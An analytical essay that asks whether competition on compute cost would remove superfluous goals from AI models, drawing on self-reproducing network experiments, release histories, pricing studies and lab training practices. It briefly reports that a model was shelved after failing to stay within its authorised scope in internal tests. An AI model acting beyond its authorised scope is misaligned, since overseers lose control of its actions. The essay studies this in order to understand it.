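What Hintze calls an organism is a small neural network that has memorized one text. This text is its genome and contains a program for training another network. A surrounding program, the "box", prompts the network with a fixed phrase, records the text it emits byte by byte (a byte is roughly one character), and runs the program in that text. The program sets up a new network with random weights and trains it on the emitted text. The trained network is the offspring, and the box then prompts it in the same way.

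Mutations come from sampling errors. The model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained model puts almost all the probability on the correct byte, while a poorly trained one makes occasional mistakes. The offspring inherits a mistake by learning the text that contains it.

Most mistakes hit the program code and break it, so the offspring is not viable. To allow gradual change as well, Hintze added 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together determine five training settings, including the network's width, the maximum number of training steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). A mistake in one of these lines shifts a setting slightly but cannot crash the program.

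Hintze measures how much computation an organism's development takes by multiplying the number of training steps by the number of arithmetic operations in the first step. The unit is the TFLOP, a trillion operations. Unlike time, this measure does not depend on how fast or busy the computer is.

### A population with a fixed budget

For the population experiment, Hintze deliberately built a poor ancestor, with about 27,000 weights and a very low learning rate. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. If errors occurred independently in each byte, the error rate was about one byte in 950.

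The population had 100 places. In each generation, every organism received 40 TFLOP and used part of it for its own development and the rest to produce offspring at 1 TFLOP each. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Non-viable offspring took up places but could not reproduce. Organisms were not scored on a test, so one could improve its chances of leaving successors only by producing more offspring or by making more of them viable. This process passes all four tests for selection on development compute, because organisms inherit differences in how much compute they need to develop, and these differences affect how many successors they leave.

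After 16 generations, 92% of the average viable organism's offspring were exact copies, which corresponds to about one wrong byte in 33,000. Two mutations account for the improvement, and all 88 viable organisms in the last generation had both.

The earlier mutation made the network slightly wider and lengthened its training. It raised the compute needed for development by 19%, from 15.6 to 18.5 TFLOP, but still swept the population. The mutant had enough compute for only 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of the 21 were exact copies, whereas Hintze counted 2 among an ancestor's 24. On those figures, the mutant could have needed up to 37 TFLOP and, with only three offspring, still left more exact copies than the ancestor's average of about 1.3.

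The later mutation raised the learning rate. It reduced the compute required to 14.5 TFLOP and increased the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25. The number of offspring rose by 19%, while the proportion of exact copies rose from 57% to 84%, so most of the advantage came from more accurate copying. Someone who looked only at how much compute the winners used might attribute their success to using less of it.

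Biologists know of similar cases in which a slower replicator wins. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes experiments in Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, in which slow replicators outcompeted faster ones at high mutation rates because mutations did them less harm. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, confirmed the effect in populations of a virus. Hintze's mutant won by making fewer errors rather than by tolerating them better, but in all these cases reproducing reliably was a greater advantage than reproducing quickly or with few resources.

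The result comes from one population, and a memory failure on the computing cluster destroyed the offspring of 39 organisms in the initial generation. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable, few enough for drift to overwhelm a small difference in compute use. The experiment is good evidence that a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a 19% compute penalty, but it did not test a 2% penalty with everything else equal. The outcome in that case can be calculated from the budget rule.

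### A 2% cost that removes no offspring

An organism's number of offspring, k, depends on its budget B, its development cost C and the price R of each offspring:

k = max(0, ⌊(B − C) / R⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down, because an organism cannot produce part of an offspring. With a budget of 40 TFLOP and 1 TFLOP needed per offspring, the ancestor has 40 − 15.6 = 24.4 TFLOP left after development, enough for 24 offspring. A trait that raises the compute needed for development by 2%, to 15.912 TFLOP, leaves 24.088 TFLOP, which is still enough for 24 offspring. If the trait has no other effect, it does not reduce its bearer's fitness, and selection would not remove it over any number of generations.

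| Development cost (TFLOP) | Change from the ancestor | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | −7% | 25 |
| 15.3 | −2% | 24 |
| 15.6 | none | 24 |
| 15.9 | +2% | 24 |
| 16.1 | +3% | 23 |
| 18.5 | +19% | 21 |

Using 2% less compute gains nothing either, since a 25th offspring is possible only if development takes 15 TFLOP or less. Using 3% more loses the organism one of its 24 offspring, so s jumps from zero to 4.2%. Even then, 16 generations would reduce the type that uses more compute only from half of a large population to about 34%, and its fall from 99% to 1% would take about 216 generations.

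The protection lasts only as long as the unused 0.4 TFLOP. If a second trait adds another 2%, the total is about 16.2 TFLOP and the organism loses an offspring. If organisms start with different remainders, a 2% rise makes some lose an offspring but not others, and the average loss is close to the 1.3% that the formula gives without rounding. Rounding therefore hides a small increase in compute most completely when all the competitors use nearly the same amount.

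The effect of an increase also depends on whether C or R rises. An organism spends C once, on development, but spends R again on every offspring. If R rose by 2% instead, 24.4 TFLOP would be enough for only 23 offspring. Hintze kept R the same for every organism, so differences in R could not be inherited. A per-task cost in a commercial system resembles R more than C, because users incur it with every task.

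Real hardware also has thresholds of this kind. Graphics processors divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks called tiles and process many at once. In one example in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, increasing one side of a matrix from 136 to 256 entries does not change the running time, because the number of tiles stays the same. In another, an increase from 1,536 to 1,544 entries, about half a per cent, roughly doubles the running time. The chip can process 108 tiles together, and the slightly larger matrix needs 117, so nine need a second pass. NVIDIA forced a particular tile size for the first measurement, and its software normally chooses narrower tiles to reduce the effect. Still, a slightly larger network may take no extra time, or far more than its extra arithmetic would suggest.

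### Selection on speed alone

In an earlier experiment with the same ancestor, Hintze drew the parents of each generation in proportion to 1/C. This rule has no threshold, so an organism that uses 2% more compute is 2% less likely to be picked in every draw, however little is left in anyone's budget. The advantage of using less compute also has no upper limit. With the fixed budget, an organism that needed no compute to develop would have 40 offspring, only two-thirds more than the ancestor. When parents are drawn by 1/C, an organism that uses a thousandth as much compute as its rivals is drawn a thousand times as often.

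In generation 17, a mutant with damaged settings barely trained its model and took 99 of the 100 draws. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

This is the clearest case in these experiments of selection for lower compute use, and it removed the training that reproduction required. The mutant won under the rule for choosing parents, but it had no fitness in the ordinary sense of leaving descendants. A company that picked its next model only by running cost would have the same problem, though most companies would notice that the model did not work.

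### Three single lineages

Following a population for hundreds of generations takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also ran single lineages. In each step of this procedure, a hill climb, several children of one parent compete, and the best child replaces the parent even if the parent was better. Because only one child survives each step, the procedure cannot show two types competing for shares of a population over many generations.

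Two of the lineages used the fitness measure

F = A² / C

where A is the fraction of an organism's test offspring that are viable and C is its average development cost. Accuracy enters twice because F estimates the number of viable grandchildren per unit of compute. Each step compared two children and tested each with six offspring. If one child has six viable offspring and the other has five, the second scores 31% lower at equal cost. A 2% saving cannot make up for that. If all the offspring of both children are viable, however, a 2% saving can decide the contest in one step, provided that variation between training runs does not hide it.

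One of these lineages started with a genome that included an abridged short story, which each model had to copy but never used. The compute needed per copy fell from 60 to 0.0026 TFLOP, a factor of more than 20,000. During this reduction, the lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to earlier pieces. A model that only has to recite one fixed text doesn't need attention, because it can store which byte belongs at each position. This supports the argument about compute, since the lineage lost a compute-intensive ability it did not need when compute was scarce.

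The story is closer to the superfluous goal that, according to the cost argument, competition should remove. It took up 38% of the ancestor's genome, and every copy had to include it. By step 300, two deletions had shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, about 60% of its original length, so later copies took less compute. A passage disappears only if a sampling error deletes it and the offspring still works. Selection for lower compute use had produced enormous savings elsewhere, while much of the useless text survived. Two deletions in one lineage are too few to tell whether they persisted because they saved compute or by luck.

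The other lineage carried 100 facts in question-and-answer form and used the same fitness measure, but no beneficial mutation appeared in it. Of the 601 children that Hintze tested, only one developed into a different model, so selection had almost no variation to act on. Selection did not act on the answers, and by the end mutations had altered 26 of the fact lines and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions. Since there was only one lineage of each kind, the contrast with the story lineage may be partly luck. The result does show that hundreds of steps of selection for lower compute use can leave compute use unchanged if no variants that use less appear.

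For the third lineage, Hintze left compute out of the fitness measure and scored only a simple game, in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The genome contained a 64-letter table that controlled the agent, and the training program deliberately made the model uncertain about those letters, so that about four of them changed in each offspring. At step 2, a mutation interfered with the rule for ending training early, and two out of three organisms trained for the maximum number of steps. This doubled the compute used per copy from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, an increase fifty times as large as a 2% rise. The lineage still reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

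### Populations that inherit weights

In all these experiments, each offspring had to learn its genome from scratch. Hintze also tried an arrangement that takes less compute, in which an organism passes on its weights directly. The text it emits is now a program that copies the weights and makes small random changes to some of them. The offspring inherits the changed weights, which determine the text it emits.

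Hintze ran 100 populations from each of four ancestors with different mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. That is more than five times the 914 rounds a trait with a 1% disadvantage takes to fall from 99% to 1%. But fitness depended only on whether the program worked and how well it played the block-catching game, so a working program would have had no disadvantage from using more compute (s = 0) in any generation.

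Even selection on the game raised average accuracy among viable organisms only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. Each additional success in the 80 trials raised fitness by 20%, a far stronger pressure than a difference of a few per cent in compute use. Most mutations that changed the text damaged the copying program rather than improving the play. At the highest mutation rate, most of the populations died out as the damage accumulated.

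Another twelve populations at that rate stopped changing. In each, a mutation had disabled the instruction that alters the weights, so every child was an exact copy. This mutation spread because exact copies avoided the harmful mutations that killed rivals' offspring. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 further populations, all of them died out. Even over thousands of generations, a lineage may not keep producing variants that use less compute or perform better, because selection can favour lineages that stop varying.

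### The cost of a generation with large models

Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 0.6 billion weights, to test whether a real language model could reproduce by teaching. Hintze estimates that the model's original training took on the order of 10²³ operations. The compute budget for the entire population experiment was 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations (100 organisms at 40 TFLOP each per generation, for 16 generations), less than a millionth of the training compute.

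Because the model cannot recite its training data, the child learned from text the parent wrote and from the parent's probabilities for each next token. Hintze had also trained the parent to output a genome, which the child learned to copy almost perfectly. The child inherited general ability much less completely. After two billion tokens, or about two days on a data-centre processor, it had about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on seven benchmarks. It retained more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and agreed with its parent less on text unlike the parent's own writing. A wasteful habit that appears in most of a model's output would therefore probably pass to a child easily, while a rarely expressed goal might be lost through poor copying, even without selection against it.

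The rates of change in the small models do not carry over to large ones. Hintze's organisms do little besides reproduce and, in some cases, perform one narrow task, so changing a single setting can multiply their fitness several times. A large model has many uses, and its developers can keep a compute-heavy design for reasons unrelated to how much compute it needs to copy itself. But for large models too, the effect of using more compute depends on the rule that turns compute into successors. The same 2% increase in compute use had no effect under the fixed budget with rounding, lowered the chance of becoming a parent by 2% when Hintze drew parents by speed, and would have had no effect when selection depended only on the game.

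Repeating the population experiment with good copies of Qwen3-0.6B would be very slow. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Sixteen such generations would take about 72 years, although using many cards in parallel would reduce that time.

The largest models would cost too much to train for such an experiment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. If a single run cost $50 million, a tenth of the amount spent on those final runs, training 100 models in each of 16 generations would cost $80 billion, or 16 times OpenAI's research and development compute spending for 2024.

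## Successive model releases since 2018

In everyday speech, a new generation of AI is a new model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. For commercial models, unlike Hintze's, the number of generations depends on which releases one counts, and reasonable counts differ by a factor of four or more.

### Ways of counting releases

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Its later whole-numbered models are GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The five intervals between these releases averaged 20 months, and OpenAI had not released GPT-7 by the end of November 2026.

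Adding GPT-3.5, 4.1, 4.5, the six versions from 5.1 to 5.6, 6.1 and 6.2 brings the total to 17 version numbers, or 16 steps. The numbers are only a rough guide to release order, since GPT-4.1 came out two months after GPT-4.5. The count also leaves out GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Releases came much faster in 2026. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. These six announcements came an average of 26 days apart over 19 weeks. If each were a round of selection, a type with a 5% disadvantage would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 13 years.

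However, these models belong to separate lines, so most were not successors to the model released just before them. Astra is OpenAI's most capable line, Sol is a cheaper one for everyday work, and Luna and Terra each offer a different balance of ability and price. Over those 19 weeks, OpenAI released one successor in the Astra line and three in the Sol line. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI must have been working on it well before any customer could try GPT-6 Sol. Customers' reactions to the earlier model can therefore hardly have shaped the later one.

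Another method is to count how often the top model in a ranking changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives 17 changes of leader from then until around the end of June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At the same pace, there would have been about 20 changes by the end of November.

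Some of these changes in the lead may be artefacts of measurement. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead from o1 in March 2025, a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, as do those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which took the lead 16 days later. Epoch AI also fits all the scores jointly, so new test results can shift the scores of old models and may change which model led in the past.

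The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of leader between companies since GPT-4. If the two counts are compatible, a company overtook its own model in at least five of the 17 changes. The other changes don't fit the definition of a round very well either. A company that loses the lead keeps developing its own models, which do not descend from the new leader. The index also measures only capability, so a model can take the lead however much it costs to run.

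### What so few rounds can do

Lo and Zhao's cycles of three months to a year give another estimate of roughly 8 to 34 rounds between mid-2018 and December 2026. The table shows what each count would mean for a disadvantaged type that began as half of a large population, assuming generously that every step was a full round of selection and that the disadvantage applied in each.

| What counts as a round | Rounds | Costly share at s = 1% | Costly share at s = 5% |
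|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number GPT models | 5 | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| One-year cycles | 8 | 48.0% | 39.9% |
| All GPT version numbers | 16 | 46.0% | 30.6% |
| Changes of leader to June 2026 | 17 | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| Three-month cycles | 34 | 41.5% | 14.9% |

At a 1% disadvantage per round, the choice of count hardly matters, because the disadvantaged type keeps more than two-fifths of the population in every case. At 5%, the choice matters a good deal, but the disadvantaged type still makes up about 15% of the population after 34 rounds. To fall from half of the population to 1%, it would need a disadvantage of about 13% per round over 34 rounds, or 60% per round over five.

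These figures also leave out drift, which can easily outweigh a disadvantage of 5% when only about ten product lines compete.

### What a new model inherits

Traits pass most faithfully from one release to the next when the later model starts from the earlier one's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-V3 from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens and released it in December 2024. A month later, it released R1, a reasoning model made by further training the base version of V3. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, also started from that base. If V3 had picked up a superfluous goal in its original training, R1 and V3.1 would have started with that goal and kept it unless further training removed it.

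OpenAI has used continued training too. It made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 further on examples and ratings from people. In 2021, its researchers tried training Codex, a model for writing computer programs, both from random weights and from the weights of existing GPT models. The results were about equally good, but training from existing weights reached them sooner. A developer who can save time this way has an economic reason to keep old weights, which also keeps whatever else those weights encode.

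OpenAI trained GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 from scratch. They had 117 million, 1.5 billion and 175 billion weights respectively, and their layers grew wider each time, so the old weights did not fit the new networks. GPT-3 kept most of GPT-2's design, and OpenAI again trained it to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has published too little about its training to show which of its flagship models were trained from scratch.

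OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained both models "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra", so the three models are siblings with a shared training recipe. It does not say whether they also share weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This is inheritance through staff and ideas, which can preserve a successful method for many years but is unlikely to preserve an accidental quirk that nobody knows about.

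Training data is an intermediate case. A developer can train a new model on text that an older one wrote, as Hintze did with Qwen, and the new model inherits mostly what appears in that text.

Inheritance by recipe makes the cost argument harder to apply to successive releases, because selection between one company's releases does little to remove a slightly wasteful goal. If the company's recipe reliably produces the goal, all its models have it, and a customer who moves from Astra to Sol has not chosen against it. If the goal arose by accident in one training run, the next model trained from scratch may well lack it, whether or not anyone preferred less wasteful models.

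A rival company with a different recipe could offer a real alternative. But its success would spread leanness only if its own line of models displaced others, or if other companies copied the part of the recipe that made its models lean. Those companies are more likely to copy something they can identify, such as a new architecture or a better way of generating training data, than to remove a defect they do not know they have.

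### Release, shelving and retirement

A developer can reject a model before any customer compares it with another. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Since the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its running costs, a scruple that kept it within scope would have improved its chances of release, even if it had made every task 5% more expensive.

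Based on the cost argument, Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weak constraints, but here weak constraints kept a model off the market. One company's decision does not show that the pressure usually works against weak constraints, and a company with less to lose might have released the model.

A shelved model can still have descendants. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. If it built the new model on GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, or reused data from its training, then GPT-6.1 Astra left a successor without ever going on sale. A popular model leaves none if its developer starts afresh. Sales are therefore an unreliable measure of fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, although they do measure a model's share of current use.

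OpenAI retires models mainly by age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes the company as saying it intends to retire models "that are two generations back" after it introduces new ones, which frees up compute for the more capable models. GPT-5.6 is to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, 24 weeks after its release. Some subscribers protested that it writes better than its replacements, and others said it was the only model they could use for cybersecurity research.

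This rule exists because compute is scarce, but it treats efficient and wasteful models of the same age alike. A model that needed 2% less compute than its contemporaries would be retired on the same day. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cited reliability and an easier choice for developers when the company announced in April 2026 that it would retire a group of older model versions.

Users have sometimes delayed a retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because, according to OpenAI (2026), some paying users wanted more time to move their work, including creative work, to another model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Customers who use OpenAI's API, which connects its models to other companies' software, can use the remaining versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027. They will lose the newer GPT-5 earlier,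 on 11 December 2026.

When a model shuts down, OpenAI recommends a replacement. Of the text models due to close between December 2026 and April 2027, 13 have a named successor, drawn from just four newer models. GPT-6 Luna is the recommended replacement for six of them, including GPT-4o, a former flagship. Measured by use, this is a large and sudden change in the population. But customers of a closing model have to move whether or not the replacement is leaner. OpenAI advises them to compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch, so cost can influence which replacement they choose, but they can't keep the old model.

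Cost has led a developer to retire a model when the difference was very large. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, and GPT-4.1 cost $2. Such a large gap is little evidence of what would happen to a model that was 2% more expensive.

### Competing on price

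Companies advertise new models as cheaper to run. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claimed a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, but noted that Fable's results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model.

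The ordinary token prices of GPT-6.2 Astra are only 20% below those of its predecessor. If only those prices applied, the new model would have to use less than 42% as many tokens to bring the cost of a task below a third of its predecessor's. The actual reduction in tokens may be smaller, because OpenAI cut the price of cached input (text that the system has already processed) by 60%. Either way, one release changed the cost of a task far more than a superfluous goal of the kind discussed here would.

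The software developer Simon Willison has each new model draw a pelican on a bicycle and publishes what each drawing cost. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), the drawing at GPT-6.2 Astra's second-highest effort setting cost 17.7 cents, about half as much as with GPT-6 Astra. At the highest setting, it cost 88.7 cents, compared with 63.2 cents for the older model. These figures are only anecdotal because there was one drawing per setting, but they show that a new model can cost less or more than its predecessor depending on the effort setting, and that the choice of setting can change the cost more than sevenfold.

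Willison also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Both companies had previously charged $10 and $50. Prices that change in such large steps don't reflect small differences in compute per token, much as rounding concealed a 2% penalty in Hintze's experiment. Customers pay for a trait that makes a model write 2% more, but the company probably absorbs the cost if a trait makes each token 2% more expensive to produce.

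### Whether completed tasks have become cheaper

Newer models often write more, so falling token prices do not show that tasks have become cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token available at the time. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated how the price of a given score changed. Their main sample excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

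On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, is 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points, and the interval runs from a modest rise in price to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and using only models with published weights, where competition leaves little room for a profit margin.

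Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though a fixed level of performance became much cheaper. Developers evidently kept building and releasing models that cost several times as much to run as their predecessors when they were also better. An extra cost of a few per cent can therefore have mattered very little in the competition for the top score.

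*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price per token would have changed if capability had stayed the same. From January 2025 to July 2026, this adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following the same models from month to month gives a fall of only 7% a year. The difference comes from new models, which offered more capability at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. In the three months with the largest falls, models already on sale contributed almost nothing.

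A fall by a factor of five to ten a year is a drop of 80% to 90%, about twice Zhu's figure. Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest ways to reach a given score on particular tests, while Zhu averaged over everything on sale and priced tokens rather than completed runs. The periods also overlap only partly, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. These differences may not explain the whole gap, because in Zhu's data even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level.

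Zhu's data do not show whether the price of a completed task has risen or fallen. Two of his three series rise and one falls, but all three are consistent with no change. In the November 2026 revision of his paper, he withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version. The main difficulty is that his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but his data include only 14 of the 87 models behind their cost frontier, too few to test the estimate.

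Gundlach and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on completed tasks, at least for science questions and mathematics, because they based their estimates on the tokens each model needed for the test itself. At the rates they found, the price of a given score falls by 5% in 8 to 12 days. At Zhu's slower rate for tokens, a 5% fall takes about five weeks. A model with a trait that makes it 5% more expensive is therefore about as good value as a model without the trait that came out one to five weeks earlier, and a developer could cancel out the disadvantage by releasing that much sooner.

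## Competing training runs inside a laboratory

Before a company releases a model, it trains many others that customers never see. Most are small, and researchers use them to decide how to train a large one. These trials far outnumber releases, so they might provide the rounds of selection that releases do not.

### From small trials to a large run

The technical report for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a typical sequence. Yandex used small experiments to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict how a larger model will behave from the results of small ones. It also tested changes to the data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) one after another, training each configuration from random weights on 2 trillion tokens. General training of the final model used 17.5 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as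 many. The process took about six months.

The search for hyperparameters alone can take thousands of runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million hours on NVIDIA H800 processors. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model reads between changes to its weights. From the results they fitted two formulas:

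learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Here N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. To check the formulas, the researchers trained 120 models with a billion weights each on 100 billion tokens, using a different combination of settings for each model. The settings that the formulas predicted gave a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 0.09% of the lowest that an exhaustive search found. Small changes around the best settings made almost no difference, so a sweep has little basis for preferring one setting there to its neighbour.

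Developers then carry the chosen settings over to larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) ran sweeps on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights and used the settings these predicted to train models with 4 and 10 billion. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used settings tuned on small models to train larger ones at three lengths of training.

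An advantage in a small trial may not carry over to a larger run. At the learning rate that Yandex's scaling laws predicted, signals in part of the network grew unstably, and the company had to add a penalty to control them. Its methods for augmenting the training data had worked in short runs, but Yandex had to revise them substantially before they helped in full training. Yandex also found that loss on held-out text predicted poorly how models would rank on benchmarks, so the choice of measure can change which candidate wins.

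### What the winner passes on

The small trials differ in their settings, and researchers compare them and use the best settings for the large run. The trials therefore pass the first three tests for a round of selection, but only for traits that belong to the recipe. Researchers usually discard the winner's weights, and with them any wasteful habit the model picked up by chance. The trial models are probably also too small to have the kind of final goal that the cost argument concerns. If so, they cannot differ in that goal while they compete.

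The final run often has no rival of its own size, so it adds no comparison between large models. Among the small trials, the 120 models with a billion weights count as one round because none of them built on another's result. A sweep gains a round when researchers use its first results to choose the next settings. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* did this by extending its grids until the best result no longer lay at an edge.

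An older method, described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017), also copies weights. It trains several networks at the same time with different hyperparameters. After a set number of steps, if a network is doing badly compared with the others, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one. The program then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly and continues training. Each replacement is a round of selection among runs that would otherwise be separate, and many rounds can occur before training ends.

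With this method, a trait that exists only in the weights can spread. If the best network has a goal that did not help it score well, its copies have that goal too. The comparison is also short-sighted. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, whereas the population method greedily favours whatever scores best at the moment and can end with a worse network. A trait that uses extra compute early and improves the score only later could disappear for the same reason.

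A stricter rule for copying makes selection weaker. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a version in which nine agents each trained for 30,000 episodes before the first comparison. An agent then picked another at random and copied its weights only if a statistical test on their last 3,000 episodes showed that the other was better. If the standard deviation of scores across episodes is half their average, and episodes are independent, an agent that was truly 1% better would pass the test only about 12% of the time. The rule prevents most copying of agents that scored higher by luck, but it also lets small disadvantages persist.

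Population-based training needs several runs of the same size, which is very difficult when one run takes most of a company's processors. A large project can still start from the weights of an earlier one, as happened with DeepSeek's models. Yandex made its previous model by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but it started its 2026 model from random weights, so that model inherited none from Qwen.

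### How many runs compete

Laboratories rarely publish how many trials they run, so spending is the main public clue. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final training runs took 12.3% of the research and development compute budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. These estimates are highly uncertain, and competing trials did not use all the remaining compute, because companies also spend it on synthetic data, basic research and models they never release.

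It is hard to estimate the number of trials from these budgets. Suppose that half of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs went to trials. The average run in Li and colleagues' study took about 270 processor-hours, or roughly $600 at a price in the middle of Denain and Wu's range. The money would have paid for about 3.7 million trials at $600 each, or 2,250 at $1 million each. The budget has also grown since then. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025.

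Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's late-stage candidates, but some appeared on Chatbot Arena, an outside ranking where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, and reported that a few companies could test several variants and withdraw scores they did not like. Many of the 27 may have come from the same large run and differed only in their final fine-tuning. Even if Meta chose among all of them, that would be one round of selection with 27 candidates. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have overstated the winner's quality by about two standard errors.

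AI agents can now run trials one after another without waiting for a researcher. Fortune (2026) described how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a coding agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. The agent kept an edit if the model's loss improved and otherwise reversed it, so later trials built on earlier successes. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Few of the experiments therefore changed the recipe.

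If the 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6% of the training time. Selection on a recipe can therefore accumulate savings of less than 1% each within days. But an edit that removes a particular waste can be selected only after the agent proposes it. Karpathy also measured the speed of training, which would not reveal a habit of writing unnecessarily long answers.

Any estimate of the number of successive selection rounds since 2018 is a guess. If a laboratory completes two six-month development cycles a year, as Yandex's schedule would allow, it has completed about 18 since the start of 2018. With ten successive choices in each cycle, that makes 180 rounds. Over 180 rounds, a trait with a 5% disadvantage would fall from 99% of a large population to about 1%, while a trait with a 1% disadvantage would fall only to 94%. Both results assume that the trait varied and the disadvantage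 applied in every round. The figure of ten choices has no published source, and it could be far too low for recent years because of automated agents.

### Selection among recipes for very small models

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that applied selection to training recipes for very small transformers. Dalla Riva counts each trained model as an individual, so he treats the updates within a training run as development, like the growth of an organism.

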